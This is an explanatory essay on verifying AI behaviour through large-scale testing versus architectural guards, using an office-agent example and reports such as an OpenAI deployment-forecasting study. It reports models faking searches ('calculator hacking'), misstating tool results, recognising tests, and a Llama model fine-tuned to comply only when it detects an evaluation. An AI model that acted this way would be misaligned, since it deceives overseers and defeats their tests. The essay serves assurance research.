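# Testing at Scale and Architectural Constraint as Ways to Verify AI Behaviour

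## What it takes to verify the behaviour of an AI system

Verifying the behaviour of an AI system means establishing, with evidence that others can check, what the system will and will not do once people rely on it. There are two broad ways to get this evidence. Testing at scale means running the system on a very large number of inputs, or observing it in wide use, and inferring its future behaviour from the results. Architectural constraint means building limits around the AI model so that certain outcomes cannot occur, whatever the model produces. People who favour different approaches are often defending different claims about the system, so it helps to separate the claims before comparing the approaches.

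The example is an office agent, an AI system that a company has given access to a shared drive, a calendar and an email account. An employee asks it to find last month's invoice from the printing firm and send it to accounts. The system searches the drive, opens some files, writes a message and sends it.

### Inside the office agent

The office agent is built around a model, a computer program that turns inputs into outputs (here, text into more text). The model cannot open a file or send anything on its own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which joins one or more models to other components such as a chat window or a content filter. An agent is a system whose added software lets the model pursue a goal over many steps and act on the world.

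When the office agent needs a file, the model produces a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool ("read file") and gives the details the tool requires (the file's location). Ordinary software then reads the file and returns its contents to the model as further input. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, call this software the agentic framework and describe it as the layer through which agents act. If engineers build the system so that every effect passes through that layer, they can set limits there without knowing anything about the model.

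A language model can normally give different answers to the same input. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce an email to the right person on one run and to the wrong person on another. If a request goes wrong in this way one time in 200, a tester who runs it twenty times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Operators can switch off the random draw, but that only fixes the answer to each exact input, so a reworded request may still get a different answer.

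With conventional software, an engineer can fall back on reading the code. A rule that refuses any file outside the projects folder may take up only a line or two that a competent reader can understand. A trained model has no such lines because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, developers do not write instructions for it. They run a training procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections between many simple units whenever the output is wrong. These strengths, called weights, are numbers, and a large model has billions of them, none labelled with a rule such as "do not email outsiders".

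*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) notes that in the early days of neural network research, McCulloch and Pitts set every connection of their small networks by hand and so knew what each one did. It tries to recover that property by having an AI agent write a network's weights directly in code, without training. To check that the result is understandable, one AI session describes the network in at most 200 words and a fresh session rebuilds it from the description alone. This is a reasonable test for a network that adds numbers, but nobody has written a 200-word description from which one could rebuild a large language model.

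Researchers have tools for inspecting trained models, but for now these give only clues about a model, well short of a full account of how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a network), describes AI agents that select and run these tools. Such an agent can check whether a model's internal activity reveals a person's gender, then alter that activity to see whether the model uses the information. The second step matters because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output. It is still unclear how much these techniques add to simpler methods, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026.

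### Testing, verification, validation and assurance

Engineers distinguish between several activities that people call "verifying" in everyday speech. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working towards common definitions for AI. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) treats testing as one of many evaluation methods, one that measures a stated characteristic by a specified, repeatable procedure. For the office agent, a test might involve giving it 5,000 sample requests and counting the misaddressed emails.

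A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, has to decide which outputs count as failures, and this can be easy or very hard. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) contrasts checking whether a temperature is below 24 degrees, which a machine can do by comparing two numbers, with checking an answer about the capital of France, which requires the grader to interpret the question and know something about the world. For a property such as fairness, the standard itself depends on who is judging. A program can check an email's address against the staff directory, but whether the email misleads its reader is a matter of judgement.

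In engineering, verification compares a system with its specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, so it covers every input in a defined set, including untested ones. According to Sifakis, this works for conventional software because engineers have a precise mathematical account of how each operation changes the program's state, and can use it to work out all the states the program could reach. A neural network also computes an exact function, but nobody has an account of that function that could be used to prove the whole system safe. Researchers have proved only restricted properties of networks, such as that an output stays stable under small, specified changes to one input. NIST likewise regards formal verification of large models as not generally achievable.

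Validation means checking whether the system suits its intended use, which requires knowledge of the users and their setting. Suppose the company's specification forbids the office agent to email anyone outside the firm, and engineers prove that the software enforces this. The agent can still put confidential figures into a calendar invitation that goes to an outside guest. The system has then passed verification but failed validation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate. Validation can't be, because it involves comparing a written requirement with needs that nobody has fully written down.

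Verification aims for assurance, which is justified confidence that a stated kind of failure will not occur, or will occur no more often than a stated rate. Bloomfield and Rushby write that much recent work has made AI systems more reliable, but that a more reliable system is not assured until somebody can give good reasons for a particular bound on its failures. Engineers usually set out those reasons in a structured argument called a safety case.

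Other sources use these words differently. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) was still inviting comment on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

### Four kinds of claim

"The office agent can find an invoice among ten thousand files and forward it" is a capability claim. A handful of successes is enough to support it. Showing that the agent can't do the task is harder, because it may have failed only because the testers worded the request badly.

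A rate claim sets an upper limit on how often something goes wrong. For example, an agent handling requests from a company's staff sends at most one in 10,000 emails to the wrong person. The claim includes a unit (per email) and a usage distribution, which is the mix of inputs and situations in actual use. The number means very little without both. If the company later lets the agent answer mail from strangers, some of whom write messages designed to trick it, the mix changes and the old figure no longer applies.

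An absence claim is a claim that a system lacks some property in all circumstances. The company might want to know that the model has no hidden objective, such as a tendency to favour one supplier that would appear only in a situation nobody has tried. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but as Sifakis points out, no finite series of passed tests can prove it. He adds that some properties cannot be determined from behaviour alone. If a system outputs that the Earth is flat, an observer cannot tell whether it is lying or mistaken without knowing what information it has. Hidden objectives pose much the same problem, since an agent that picks the favoured supplier may have done so because the price was lowest.

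A boundary claim is a claim that no effect of a forbidden type can pass from the system to the outside. Moon and Varshney proved claims of this kind for PocketFlow, a deliberately small agentic framework. Their verified version lets an agent read files only under a configured folder, call only the tools on an approved list, and take only a fixed number of steps. These limits would suit the office agent. The proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary actions, so it does not depend on the model's training or abilities. It also does not cover the content of permitted messages, so an email to an approved recipient can still contain a falsehood.

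Absence claims and boundary claims both use the word "never" and are easy to confuse. An absence claim is about the model, for example that it has no tendency to leak the payroll file. A boundary claim is about the software around the model, for example that the agent cannot read the payroll file, and it could be true even if the model would leak the file given the chance.

### Three strengths of guarantee

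Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the cases they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the cases that testers have tried. A distributional guarantee covers a stated mix of cases, and so extends to untried cases from the same mix. A universal guarantee covers every case in a defined set. If S(g) stands for the set of scenarios that a guarantee g covers, the ranking is

S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal),

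where ⊆ means "is contained in".

The ranking applies only to guarantees about the same property, so a universal guarantee about file access cannot replace a distributional one about truthful emails. A universal guarantee also covers only the defined set, which in the PocketFlow proof contains every action that the framework's interface can express. As Moon and Varshney acknowledge, the proof would not cover a flaw in the operating system that opened another route to the disk.

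Their classification of particular methods is also open to question. They seem right to class red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that provoke failures, as empirical. But they seem generous in classing training on human feedback as distributional where its assumptions hold, because such training shifts a model's behaviour on a mix of examples without measuring how often the model still fails. Testers can estimate that rate, with a margin of error, by drawing a random sample from the usage distribution and counting the failures.

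A few trials are enough for a capability claim. A rate claim requires a distributional guarantee, and absence and boundary claims require a universal one. Proof can provide a universal guarantee for a boundary made of conventional software. No current method can provide one for the absence of a hidden objective in a large trained model, and Moon and Varshney argue that no method that acts on the model itself can ever provide more than a distributional guarantee.

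### How rare a failure must be

Bloomfield and Rushby describe four levels of assurance, each with a rough failure rate. The right-hand column below applies these rates, per email, to an office agent that sends 10,000 emails a day.

| Level of assurance | Failure rate | Failures by the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) | ten a day |
| Modest | 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | one in 100 days |
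| Strong | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | one in about 270 years |
| Exceptional | 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion) | one in about 270,000 years |

The figure for strong assurance comes from aviation. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. That is between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a permitted rate of catastrophic failure of roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby think exceptional assurance might be needed in response to talk of existential risk from AI. They call all these allocations speculative, because the right figure depends on how many systems are running, how people use them and how bad the harm would be.

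One system can need several levels of assurance at once. Weak assurance may be enough against sending a lunch invitation to the wrong colleague, but the same failure rate for emails that expose the payroll would mean ten breaches a day. The number of tests needed to support a claim rises steeply with the level of assurance, and testing alone soon becomes impractical. The alternatives are also limited. *The Singapore Consensus* concludes that, with present models and methods, quantitative techniques cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

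### Trusting the model or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on this problem. In the "trustworthiness" perspective, engineers seek assurance of the model itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal safeguards and automated examination. In the "dependability" perspective, they trust the model as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler components that they have checked to a higher standard and that can block or override its output. The labels are a little arbitrary, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the two words are synonyms in their own field.

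The two perspectives use different strategies for dealing with faults. A company that takes the trustworthiness view of its office agent tries to avoid faults, and wants a model that hardly ever drafts an email to the wrong address. A company that takes the dependability view assumes that bad drafts will occur and puts a check between the draft and the mail server. Both companies may also want resilience, such as backups for restoring files the agent has deleted, though backups can't undo the leak of a document.

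Testing at scale suits the trustworthiness view and architectural constraint suits the dependability view, although engineers test guarded systems too. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards the dependability view because, they argue, high confidence that a component has no faults requires a thorough understanding of how it works inside, which trained models do not permit. They liken their approach to earlier methods for using bought-in software "of uncertain pedigree" in critical applications.

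Most real positions lie between testing at scale and architectural constraint. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the range by how much "credit" an assurance argument takes for the model's good behaviour, meaning how much it relies on that behaviour. An argument can take full credit or none, but in practice it takes some. Moon and Varshney's proof takes none, yet they still recommend that critical deployments add red-teaming and methods that work on the model.

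The middle ground is hard to avoid because many guards need abilities that only a learned model can provide. A self-driving car's guard, for example, must recognise other vehicles on the road. In the office, a guard that checks addresses needs only a list, but one that checks whether an email gives away a trade secret has to interpret the text. In practice, that requires a second model, whose errors somebody must also account for. Bloomfield and Rushby propose guarding that model with something simpler or different in design, and repeating this until the last guards are conventional software.

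## The case for testing at scale

Car makers crash-test cars, and rocket builders use wind tunnels, before anyone depends on the finished machine. People who favour testing at scale think similar testing can justify trust in an AI system. A company could then judge whether its office agent is fit for use without a proof or a full account of what happens inside the model.

### The argument from engineering

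The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for mathematical work on AI safety, pointed readers to a 2019 forum discussion of the view that powerful AI requires "proof-level guarantees" (*September 2019 Newsletter*, 2019). The person who opened the discussion separated two claims. The moral claim is that, with so much at stake, it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without something like a proof that it will be beneficial. The second claim is a prediction that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without such a proof. The questioner was unsure about the moral claim but rejected the prediction, because people have good reason to be confident of many things they cannot prove. For example, someone setting out to catch a flight can be confident of getting on board without having proof, and without having learned how by missing a series of earlier flights.

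The questioner then pointed to wind tunnels and crash tests. A defender of proof replied that no engineering discipline places most of its confidence in tests. Engineers use principles they understand to design something that ought to work, then test it to catch mistakes, such as mixed-up units, or phenomena nobody had thought of, such as the effect of wind on a bridge. They can also add a safety margin by making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which number to double in a language model to make it safer.

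A later essay, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, describes the same practice in more detail. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) The essay is by a physicist, now working on AI safety, whose colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Such engineers model how the tolerance of each part affects the performance of the whole, and compare the models with measurements from vibration, vacuum and radiation tests. The component worked the first time, although nobody could have tested it in the Sun's atmosphere beforehand.

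The essay is a reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged AI researchers to adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages of documentation that set out specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use. The essay objects that nobody could write such a document for an AI that founds and runs a company, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had foreseen. One reader replied that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, and that these get longer as the models improve.

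The objection seems right about engineering, and it weakens the analogy with crash tests, which persuade people partly because engineers know why steel folds as it does. But the case for testing doesn't need the analogy. A random sample shows how often something happens, even if no one knows why it happens, as long as the sample resembles the cases that matter. A company testing an office agent that forwards invoices can meet that condition fairly well by sampling its own employees' requests.

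### Recognising a failure without defining it

The two sides in the 2019 discussion also disagreed about whether there is anything exact to prove. A programmer who understands what it means for a list to be in order can write a sorting program and, with a little more work, prove that it always succeeds. The defender of proof expected the same to be true of AI safety once researchers had found the missing concepts. The questioner doubted that "deception" or "aligned" has a clean formal definition, but thought that people can reliably identify the extreme cases. For example, someone reading the messages between Alice and Bob may well be able to tell that Bob is manipulating Alice, but it is much harder to prove that Bob will never manipulate anyone.

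An office agent that reports "invoice sent" when it knows it has sent nothing has deceived its user on any definition. People could disagree about whether a summary that leaves out an awkward figure is deceptive. A grader can count the clear cases and set the doubtful ones aside, which gives a usable rate for the clear cases but probably underestimates the total. Another participant in the discussion noted that a formal definition of "beneficial" would also need checking, and that researchers could gain confidence in it only by looking for flaws and finding none.

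Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in his newsletter, *AN 80 Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, that nobody has a formal statement of the problem of AI risk that avoids intuitive ideas such as "optimization" or "trying to do something". This helps the case for testing, but Shah also concluded from it that a problem this messy may take longer to solve.

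Observing AI systems in wide use also lets developers correct the problems they find. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview, Shah expected AI systems to fail in survivable ways before catastrophic ones, and developers to fix the causes. Shah's example was fairness, where people noticed that AI systems treated groups unequally and a large body of research followed. Shah's "extremely rough" guess was that there is about a 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people who now focus on the long-term future.

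The interviewers asked about failures that nobody recognises, such as a deception that passes for an ordinary mistake. Shah found it strange that a system could deliberately hide information without anyone investigating, but admitted having no particular argument that it could not happen. So the optimism depends partly on how good the graders are and on what companies do after a grader flags a problem.

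### Forecasting a model's behaviour before release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) sample from real use to test whether a developer can predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. They think ordinary safety tests predict this badly, because the tests cover too few situations and rely on prompts chosen because they cause trouble, and models can often tell that they are being tested.

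Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any important discoveries to the list, fix a grader for each item, and freeze the rate at which it flags the new replies. This rate is the forecast.
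5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

r_c(X → Y) is the rate of misbehaviour c when model X writes the replies and model Y's conversations supply the context. The team uses this rate to estimate r_c(X), the rate once X is in use. The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how a user and the new model would adapt to each other over several turns. In early experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the estimates.

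Step five distinguishes this from an ordinary test score. Later use can show that a forecast of 20 hateful replies per 100,000 was wrong, but it cannot contradict a score showing that a model gave unsafe answers to 5% of a set of difficult prompts. If the company publishes its forecast, outsiders can hold the company to it.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to the reasoning versions of four ChatGPT models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after identifying details were automatically removed. They left out business accounts, programming traffic, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the results cover only part of what people do with the models.

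The graders were instances of GPT-5 with instructions for each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven categories cover harmful content and harm to vulnerable users, such as hate, helping with violence or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern honesty and conduct, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The team compared its forecasts with those from two other methods. One was to use OpenAI's existing set of challenging prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave and cover nine of the 20 categories. The other was to assume that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

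### What the forecasts got right

Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But some of that correlation arises because failure rates differ so widely between categories. In GPT-5.4, invented facts were nearly 90 times as common as unsafe replies about self-harm, so anyone who knew roughly which failures are common and which are rare would have scored fairly well.

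Predicting the direction of change is a harder test. Among the categories that both methods cover, 13 real rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses came from one category, extremism, where they drew no failures from any model and so gave no prediction. This is a weakness in a test set, but it means that at most three of the misses were predictions in the wrong direction. When small changes are also counted, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

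Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the accuracy varied. The figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
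| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method at its best. False reports about tools roughly tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A company with that forecast would have known about the problem in time to delay the release.

The audit in step three has also detected one real misbehaviour, though only in hindsight. GPT-5.1 had introduced what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The audit detected this when they ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1. They knew of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic over the period, so the evidence for the audit's sensitivity is a single, fairly common example.

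### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest rival proved hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, simulation came closer than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The team had chosen the scoring rule in advance. If a grader flags K replies out of N and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is larger the more surprising the forecast makes the observed count. The test for an overall improvement gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no evidence of one.

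Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that their pipeline's fixed bias harms accuracy most in those categories. Simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. This explanation is fair, but it is of limited help to a forecaster, who does not know before release which rates will change.

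The advantage over challenging prompts is also less certain than the headline result suggests. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and these did not beat the baseline convincingly (p = 0.13). It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. These did much better (p = 0.006). Later the team found an error that had made the baseline look weaker than it was, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not treat the result as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

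The largest error was for calculator hacking, which the audit had caught in GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast also implied a fall from GPT-5.2, whereas the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations, so that only the simulated environment could differ from real use. Most of the largest errors remained. When they compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in old and new conversations, the largest difference was a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected it. If they are right, the worst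 errors came from engineering faults rather than changes in what users asked, which is encouraging for the method. Later forecasts will be needed to test whether the correction worked.

Even a perfect simulation would be estimating a rate of misbehaviour that changes over time. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models. Some of the weekly variation probably reflects changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions after release. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations in future.

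### Whether the model can recognise the test

Most safety tests would be worthless for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, whether or not this changes its behaviour. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in real conversations, simulated conversations and traditional tests, which included mathematics problems, programming tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming.

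The researchers first gave complete transcripts to a separate instance of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the production conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". Many of the production conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

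A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while working on a task. The team therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of production conversations and in 1.2–26.8% of samples from the two groups of alignment tests. The team also used a broader category, which it calls metagaming, for any reasoning about how the model's work is overseen or graded. This appeared in 0.12% of production conversations and in up to 76% of alignment-test samples.

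On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. This is perhaps the method's clearest advantage, because it follows from the design. The context is a real conversation, so the model sees few signs that it is being tested. However, two of the measures depend on the model writing down its suspicions, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly.

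### Agents and outside auditors

Regenerating a reply is simple when the reply is only text, but each step the office agent takes depends on what its last tool call returned. The tester can't easily recreate the drive exactly as it was last month, and running an unreleased model on the live drive could cause the leaks the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by having another model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 programming sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with the company's coding agent, Codex. The simulating model could see the original session, including what each tool had returned. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from the date of the session, look up tool responses from other sessions, and read from network services without changing anything.

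To measure realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 was shown a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The simulated version fooled the judge 11.6% of the time with none of these aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. These results make testing at scale plausible for agents, although a simulation that fools one model as judge could still differ from real use in ways that affect another model.

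The method also favours the developer, which holds the private conversations. To see how well outsiders could do, the team used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would get 50%.

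Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When the graders worked without it, the average error in the conduct categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference the team could not distinguish from chance. An auditor with public data could therefore give a rough warning about common failures and apply the same test to models from several companies.

### The claims that sampling can support

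The company could test the office agent by running last month's requests through a new model in a simulated office, counting the misaddressed emails and calculating the rate per email. It could also compare two models this way, though the OpenAI results suggest that the direction of a large change is more reliable than the exact figure.

Both uses assume that next month's requests will resemble last month's. One reader of *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* proposed aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a single model response resist a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. The author compared this to engineering a vehicle for a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Williams and colleagues are similarly cautious about their forecasts, which held up across several GPT-5 releases. They do not offer this as evidence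 that the method would still work after a sudden jump in a model's abilities.

Sample size limits how rare a failure testing can reveal. For GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. A new kind that occurred in one reply in 35,000 would have produced about 20 cases in that sample, with about a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. Assuming the audit would detect any kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times, any new kind is probably rarer than one in 35,000 replies. That rate lies between the weak and modest levels of assurance that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. At that rate, an office agent that sends 10,000 emails a day could still make an undetected kind of error about twice a week.

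Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. They suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias this introduces, which is one of several statistical ways to estimate rare failures.

One confirmed case of calculator hacking also refutes the absence claim that a model never fakes a search. But the experiments could not establish an absence claim, and they were not designed to verify a boundary claim.

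## The case that no amount of testing is enough

Some critics argue that no number of passed tests could establish certain claims about an AI's behaviour. If a company has tried its office agent on 5,000 requests, they think trying 5,000 more would be pointless for establishing those claims. They give three main arguments: tests are finite, a model may behave well only while someone is testing it, and no algorithm can decide in general how programs will behave.

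### The argument from finite cases

1. The claim that a system never does something covers every situation it could meet.
2. Testers can try only some of those situations.
3. Success in the situations they try does not logically guarantee success in the rest.
4. Therefore no set of passed tests can prove the claim.

The conclusion follows, but the premises are also true of conventional software, and engineers learn a great deal from testing that. This is partly because they can measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Suppose the office agent's software opens a file only if the file is in the projects folder and the employee has permission to read it. Engineers can check that their tests run every line (statement coverage) and produce both outcomes of each decision (branch coverage). A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition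 can change the result on its own. Three tests are enough here: one in which both conditions hold, one in which only the folder condition fails, and one in which only the permission condition fails.

These measures show engineers what they have not yet tried, although, as Sifakis notes, they don't prove that code is free of defects. Learned systems have no useful equivalent. A tester could find requests that activate every unit in the agent's model, but nobody knows how those activations relate to the situations that matter, such as two employees who share a surname. Testers also can't rely on the common shortcut of testing the hardest cases and assuming that easier ones will go well. Sifakis reports that, in simulation, an AI driving system that gets through a complex intersection may still fail at a simpler one.

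*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates the argument with a toy system that takes a number between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if the number is above a hidden threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between those two values. A million tests outside that interval would not distinguish them.

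Yet one well-chosen test can almost always show whether the system is aligned. If the system outputs 1 for the input 0.05, θ must be below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If it outputs 0, the system is misaligned, unless θ is exactly 0.05. (Agarwal's proof rules out such a test by fixing the tests first and then placing the pass mark in a gap between them.) The single test works because the tester knows that the system has only one threshold. So finite tests can support a universal claim if the tester also has good reason to believe something about how the untested cases relate to the tested ones, but nobody has an assumption as strong as the single threshold for a large language model.

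*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions developers make when they conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it failed test tasks. They assume that the testers have thought of every route to harm, that a model that fails the test task can't do the real one, and that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the worry is misuse by people, because testers can consult experts and give themselves better access to the model than its users will have. They see no clear way to justify them for a model that acts on its own, which might find a route that no human has considered.

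The more direct reply is that many useful claims are about how often something happens, and a random sample of requests can support them without covering every request. Agarwal accepts that testers can limit the chance of certifying a bad system this way, but points out that nobody has a true measure of alignment against which to calibrate the limit. Testers do have such a measure for misaddressed emails, because they can check the addresses against the staff directory.

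This reply works as long as future requests resemble the sample. It is much weaker against an attacker, who can search for the one message in a million that makes the agent leak the payroll and then send that message repeatedly. It also helps little with failures so serious that the company cannot accept even one.

### The argument from identical records

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, are concerned with models that might conceal something. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

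1. A behavioural test records only what a model does during the test.
2. A model with a hidden objective could behave in every test exactly like a model without one.
3. Results that two hypotheses predict equally well do not favour either of them.
4. Therefore passing behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective.

More tests would not help here, even infinitely many, if the model recognised each one.

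Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the argument formally. Let θ and θ′ now stand for two hypotheses about what a model is really disposed to do. They are equivalent under a given set of tests if

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible set of results D.

No analysis of the results can then separate them. The most that testers can identify is the whole group of hypotheses that fit.

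To show that a real language model can behave in this way, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised training to fine-tune a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. This shows that such models can exist, though not that they arise without someone building them. The model also behaved differently when the prompt only implied an evaluation, so a tester who varied the wording might have caught it.

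Seth and Sankarapu use the term "fragile assurance" for safety claims that receive more trust than their evidence warrants. A claim is fragile if either of two things is true:

- An independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions.
- The evidence is of the wrong kind to support the step from the results to the claim.

A fragile claim may still be true. The office agent may have no hidden preference for one supplier, but the claim that it has none is fragile if the only evidence is a large number of sensible purchases made during tests.

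The two conditions describe different problems. OpenAI's forecasts of how often ChatGPT would misbehave are weak on the first because outsiders don't have the private conversations, though a sample of conversations is the right kind of evidence for a rate. Publishing the data would fix the first problem, but it wouldn't help the claim about the supplier, which fails the second condition.

Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural testing is often adequate for claims that testers can break into measurable parts and that would do only moderate harm if wrong, such as limits on demographic bias, robustness to specified changes in the input, or narrow limits on ability. They consider it insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, and for those claims they also want evidence from inside the model.

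When others object that aviation and medicine manage with tests and safety cases, proponents of this view reply much as critics of the crash-test analogy do, and add that physics or chemistry limits the conditions that aircraft and medicines will meet. They say they would change their minds if, for example, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release, over two or three years, without looking inside the model.

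### Passing a test as a likelihood ratio

Premise 2 says only that a model *could* hide perfectly. How much this matters depends on how well a real model would hide, and Bayes' rule shows how. Let H be the hypothesis that the office agent secretly favours one supplier, and C the hypothesis that it doesn't. Then

odds of H after the tests = odds of H before × P(pass | H) / P(pass | C).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If both models are certain to pass, it equals 1 and the odds do not change, however many tests the company runs.

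Now suppose the hiding model slips once in 1,000 tests on average. Its chance of passing n independent tests is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% for 1,000 tests and 0.7% for 5,000. The table starts from a 10% probability that the model is hiding something. It assumes that a clean model always passes and that the grader detects every slip.

| Tests passed | If a hiding model never slips | If it slips once in 1,000 | If it slips once in a million |
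|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.9% | 9.99% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 0.07% | 9.96% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.0005% | 9.9% |

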